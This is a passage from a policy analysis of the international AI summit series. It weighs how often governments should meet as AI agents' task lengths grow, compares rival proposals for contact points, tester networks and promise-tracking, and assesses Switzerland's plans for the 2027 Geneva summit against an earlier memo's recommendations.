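At the faster rate, the change between annual meetings would be tenfold. Meeting every six months would reduce this to about threefold, roughly the change between annual meetings at the older rate. The Future of Life Institute thought an annual event might be too slow even at that older rate. Its figures also suggest that the seven-month doubling time was out of date. It wrote that the length of tasks AI agents could do reliably had grown from under 10 minutes to about 55 minutes in a year, which means it doubled in less than five months on average.

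This is an extrapolation, and the trend could slow down or speed up before June 2027. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a 22-fold increase in task length does not mean a 22-fold increase in risk. A model that can work alone for a month may be much more dangerous in a cyberattack, but it doesn't make the materials for a biological weapon any easier to buy.

Leaders can't meet often enough to discuss each new model, but they could agree at a summit which test results would call for action. Specialists could then meet every few months to check whether any model had produced those results. A rule about results would stay useful longer than a statement about what current models can do. Leaders would still have to agree on the rule, which would be difficult.

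The Seoul summit, with its video call for leaders and single day for ministers, was close to the interim meeting that the memo describes, and it produced the most demanding text of the series. One success doesn't prove that the format works, since the subject was new and the governments were keen, but the format is cheap enough to try again. Later hosts have held only full summits, with no interim meetings between them.

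Frequent meetings would be hardest on countries with few officials who know the subject. Velasco and colleagues also warn that summits held too close together could become repetitive, because nobody would have had time to carry out the promises made at the previous one.

### Rival designs

The memo is mainly about which governments should attend the summits. Other groups have focused on what happens to the countries that don't attend and to the promises made once a summit is over.

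The Future of Life Institute wants every country, even those without an AI safety institute, to name an official contact for AI safety who can receive warnings and share knowledge. It also asked the Indian hosts to give senior officials a closed briefing on how people had misused advanced AI. Its example was a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Such a briefing would be an easy way to give many governments the same evidence, but with officials from 100 countries present, the speakers could probably say little that was not already public.

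The institute also supported a separate network of testers in the Global South, which it expected organisers to announce in New Delhi. With this network, governments outside the core could check a model themselves instead of relying on foreign results. Imane Bello, who wrote the recommendations, had also contributed to the 2025 memo. The two designs are compatible, and a core of sixteen would be easier to defend if the other governments had contacts, briefings and testers of their own.

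A more modest design is a public list of promises. More than 65 people from governments, companies, research institutes and campaign groups discussed the idea at an online workshop in May 2026, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). They wanted each promise to have a named owner and a deadline, with a review between summits and some independent checking. One of their models was a traffic-light system for following up the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights record.

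If such a list had existed in 2024, it would have shown the threshold proposals as due at the Paris summit, with nobody named as responsible for them. That would have been embarrassing enough to make somebody act. But a list can only include the promises that governments and companies make. After New Delhi, the new entries would have been about testing AI in more languages and studying how people use it.

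In all five regional groups, the workshop's participants put human rights first and wanted the summit to address present harms, such as biometric surveillance and the energy use of data centres, as well as frontier risks. If the Swiss gave them a formal part in setting the agenda, as they asked, the summit could be fairer but focus less on frontier risks. Velasco and colleagues would avoid this conflict by sending most of these subjects to the open track, but campaigners might reasonably object that the decisions would then be made elsewhere.

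### What had changed by July 2026

*One Year Later*, a July 2026 update by Velasco and colleagues, found that the summits had grown but were still informal. Each host set its own agenda, and the secretariat was still improvised. The clearest progress was that governments now knew the hosts through 2028, although naming the next three had taken about thirteen months rather than the six allowed in the original timetable.

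Velasco and colleagues again argued for two tracks, technical meetings, a more durable secretariat and joint agenda planning. They were concerned that a larger public event could displace sustained work on frontier AI.

### Geneva against the recommendations

The published plans for Geneva follow the memo most closely in their links with the UN, and partly on hosting.

**Hosting.** Switzerland volunteered in June 2025, two years ahead, as the memo advised, but the decision became final only sixteen months before the summit, without a vote. The country suits the preference for neutral venues, and ThePrint reported in June 2026 that neutrality was one of the ideals behind the name "Geneva AI Summit". It is less clear whether Switzerland will host alone. Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency, says the Emirates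 will be co-chair. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* describes the Emirates only as a partner, and the plans that the Swiss Federal Council announced in August do not mention them.

**Secretariat.** Swiss ministries are organising the Geneva summit, and the government has announced no team that would continue afterwards. The Global Network Initiative reported that Swiss officials told the May workshop they were considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN, but nothing in the August plans does this. In the meantime, the non-profit Partnership on AI has offered to do part of a secretariat's job by tracking past and future summit promises, in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. That would help, though the group cannot make a government or company answer its questions.

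The Swiss have not announced a core group, and President Parmelin's remarks in New Delhi suggest they may not want one. BOOM reported that he urged smaller nations to organise so that the future of technology would not be "just in a few hands of big powers". A core group of sixteen that excluded Switzerland would be hard to reconcile with this. The hosts could still hold a small session on frontier risks during the two-day summit, as Britain did, and invite China to it.

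**Agenda.** The Swiss government set its summit's two priorities itself. It has worked with India since 2025, and in October 2026 Parmelin called India a key partner for the summit, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The Emirates are also involved, so the arrangement is close to a troika, but the three countries have published no shared plan for their summits.

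A host that controls the agenda can also put frontier risks back on it without anyone else's approval. Daniel Stauffacher, the founder of ICT4Peace, has been trying to persuade the Swiss to do this. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) lists his newspaper articles on the subject, one of which argues that it is time for Switzerland to act on the extreme risks of AI. Campaigners only need to convince the Swiss government for Geneva, whereas under the memo's plan they would have to win over a committee of sixteen.

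**Frequency.** The Swiss have announced no meeting of ministers and specialists for the sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. They have the "Road to Geneva" events instead. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) includes requests from Swiss contributors for similar workstreams and for organisers to explain how they chose subjects and participants. An open conference can collect ideas, but it is a poor place for governments to compare test results. Organisers could still hold a one-day meeting by video before June, like the leaders' session in Seoul.

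The memo recommended regular contact with **the UN and the institutes' network**, for instance by coordinating dates and sharing information. The Swiss have done well with the UN. Rösti announced the summit's dates at the UN Global Dialogue, where he also spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year, according to La Télé. A UN agency will also hold its own AI summit alongside the one in Geneva. But the August plans include no role for the institutes' network, whose members have the most experience of testing models together.
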